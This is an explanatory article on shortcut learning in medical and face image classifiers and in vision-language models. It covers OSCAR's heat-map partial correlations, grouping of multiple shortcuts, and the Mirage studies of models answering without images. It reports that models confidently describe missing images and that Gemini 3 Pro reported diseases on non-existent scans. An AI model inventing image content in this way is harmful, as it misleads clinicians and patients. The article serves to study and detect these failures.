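1. Train three networks. The network under audit detects effusion and has learned from unbalanced data, a reference network detects effusion and has learned from balanced data, and the last one predicts the patient's sex.
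2. Make a heat map with each network for every test image, divide it into blocks, and rank the blocks by average importance.
3. Take each block's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Subtract from the audited network's ranking and the sex network's ranking whatever the reference network's ranking predicts, and correlate the remainders.

The result is a partial correlation,

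ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)

where each e lists the remainders for all blocks. A high value means that the audited network and the sex network favour the same parts of the image for reasons that the task itself doesn't explain.

The X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection, but the researchers created the correlation between sex and effusion by choosing which images to include. In the training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 images with effusion showed women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it showed men. On balanced test images, a ResNet50 trained on this set was right only 26% of the time on its worst group. Its partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how the researchers divided the image.

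Achara and colleagues then added more of the rare combinations to the training data. As the correlation between sex and effusion weakened, the partial correlation for X-rays fell towards zero. In a comparable experiment with photographs of faces, where the shortcut linked gender to hair colour, the partial correlation became negative, and the maps shifted from the lower face towards the hair. They interpret this as a difference between a local shortcut in the faces and a diffuse one in the X-rays, where the contributions were spread over many blocks. They suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be partly responsible for this spread.

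They doubt this interpretation themselves. Effusion has no fixed location, so even the reference network's maps vary from patient to patient, and averaging them could make a local cue look diffuse. The maps for another network, Inception v3, suggested a more local cue on the same X-rays. The networks may also use different shortcuts for different groups of patients, and may not use breast tissue at all. OSCAR depends on heat maps too, and the experiments with planted watermarks showed that heat maps can highlight cues a network ignores.

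Using the maps as a remedy also gave mixed results. The researchers reduced the influence of the blocks associated with the shortcut and increased that of the others. This raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% for faces, but only from 26% to 30% for X-rays, where Inception v3's fell slightly. Either a diffuse shortcut or the varying location of the effusion would explain the X-ray results.

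If the cue really is diffuse, the search for a sufficient region has the same difficulty as with a planted tint, and neither the size nor the location of the region would reveal the shortcut. Test images that included enough women without effusion and men with it did reveal the problem. Probing the network for sex did not, because a simple probe could predict sex from both the unbalanced ResNet50 (AUC 0.924) and the balanced one (AUC 0.909).

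### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR's single ranking per network can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculate the correlation separately for each image. For each image, one map shows which blocks align the audited network with the shortcut network, and a second shows which align it with the reference network. They join the two maps and sort the images into groups with similar patterns. One version puts each image in a single group, while another lets an image combine several patterns.

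They applied this to five collections, including CheXpert, the skin-lesion images of ISIC 2019, and Waterbirds, where the background is deliberately made a shortcut for the type of bird. Several patterns coexisted within a collection and had different error rates, so a developer could find a large share of the errors by inspecting the riskiest groups first. Interventions based on the maps of individual groups usually worked better than those based on one map for the whole dataset.

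Someone still has to name the suspected attribute in advance, because the method needs a network that predicts it. A block on the maps counts towards the shortcut if both networks rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower than expected, so a highlighted block may be one that neither network uses much.

### Questions answered without an image

In the extreme case, a model needs none of the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, by leaving out the image. The researchers asked 200 questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose non-existent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

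They then ran four models from 2025 on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. The mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy on average across the benchmarks. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and it tended to be highest on the medical ones.

These ratios include lucky guesses, since a model that picks at random from five options is right 20% of the time. The detailed counts also show a less extreme result for one model. The table covers three of the benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The last column shows accuracy with images on the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without them.

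| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
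| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MedXpertQA and MicroVQA, where it kept only about half of its accuracy when the images were removed.

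They also trained Qwen 2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On the private test set, it ranked ahead of every vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The comparison favours the small model because it had been trained on questions from the same collection, which the radiologists and presumably the general-purpose models had not seen. Still, the result shows that a model can score high on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

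This shortcut lies in the text. The wording of a question, the choice of wrong options and the frequency of each diagnosis can all point to the answer. Masking the image can't locate these cues, and a search for a sufficient region would return an empty set. A classifier that receives only an image can't use this shortcut, though it can give a blank image the same answer as the original for other reasons.

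### Whether the models ignore the image when they have it

When a model answers without an image, the text is sufficient for that answer, but an image may still influence the answer when one is provided. Similarly, a cow classifier that can use a tag may also be able to use the cow. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim the models never use images.

Their figures show that the models often do use the images. On the MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models could answer from the text, they were right 67% to 73% of the time with the images, which is too often to be luck. The microscopy results are more worrying, because GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have stuck to the wrong answers that the text suggested, although the remaining questions may also be unusually hard.

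The prompt can change how well a model answers from text alone. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were there. Researchers often screen benchmarks for questions that don't need an image by asking models to guess. If Asadi and colleagues are right, this method will miss some of those questions.

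Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this behaviour inside two open models while the image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model responded without the image that it needed one. They reworded each question four times and kept the cases in which different wordings produced both kinds of response for the same image. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, a simple probe of the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds with 72% to 75% accuracy. A classifier given only the response text reached 59% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%.

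Another probe reached 96% to 97% on the same questions by comparing the model's activity with and without the image. This is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had also defined the labels by comparing responses with and without the image.

They propose two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the text alone or forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers from that. The second kind might explain the mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain little information. Another model classified 98% of those responses as answers to questions a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. If so, removing clues from the question text would fix only part of the problem.

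Ben-Levi and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed. The mirage-like label is also only a proxy for ignoring the image. If the text and the X-ray both point to pneumonia, a model that uses the X-ray will give the same answer with and without it, and the response will be labeled mirage-like. Keeping the question but substituting a healthy patient's X-ray would distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it, because the model that uses it should change its answer.
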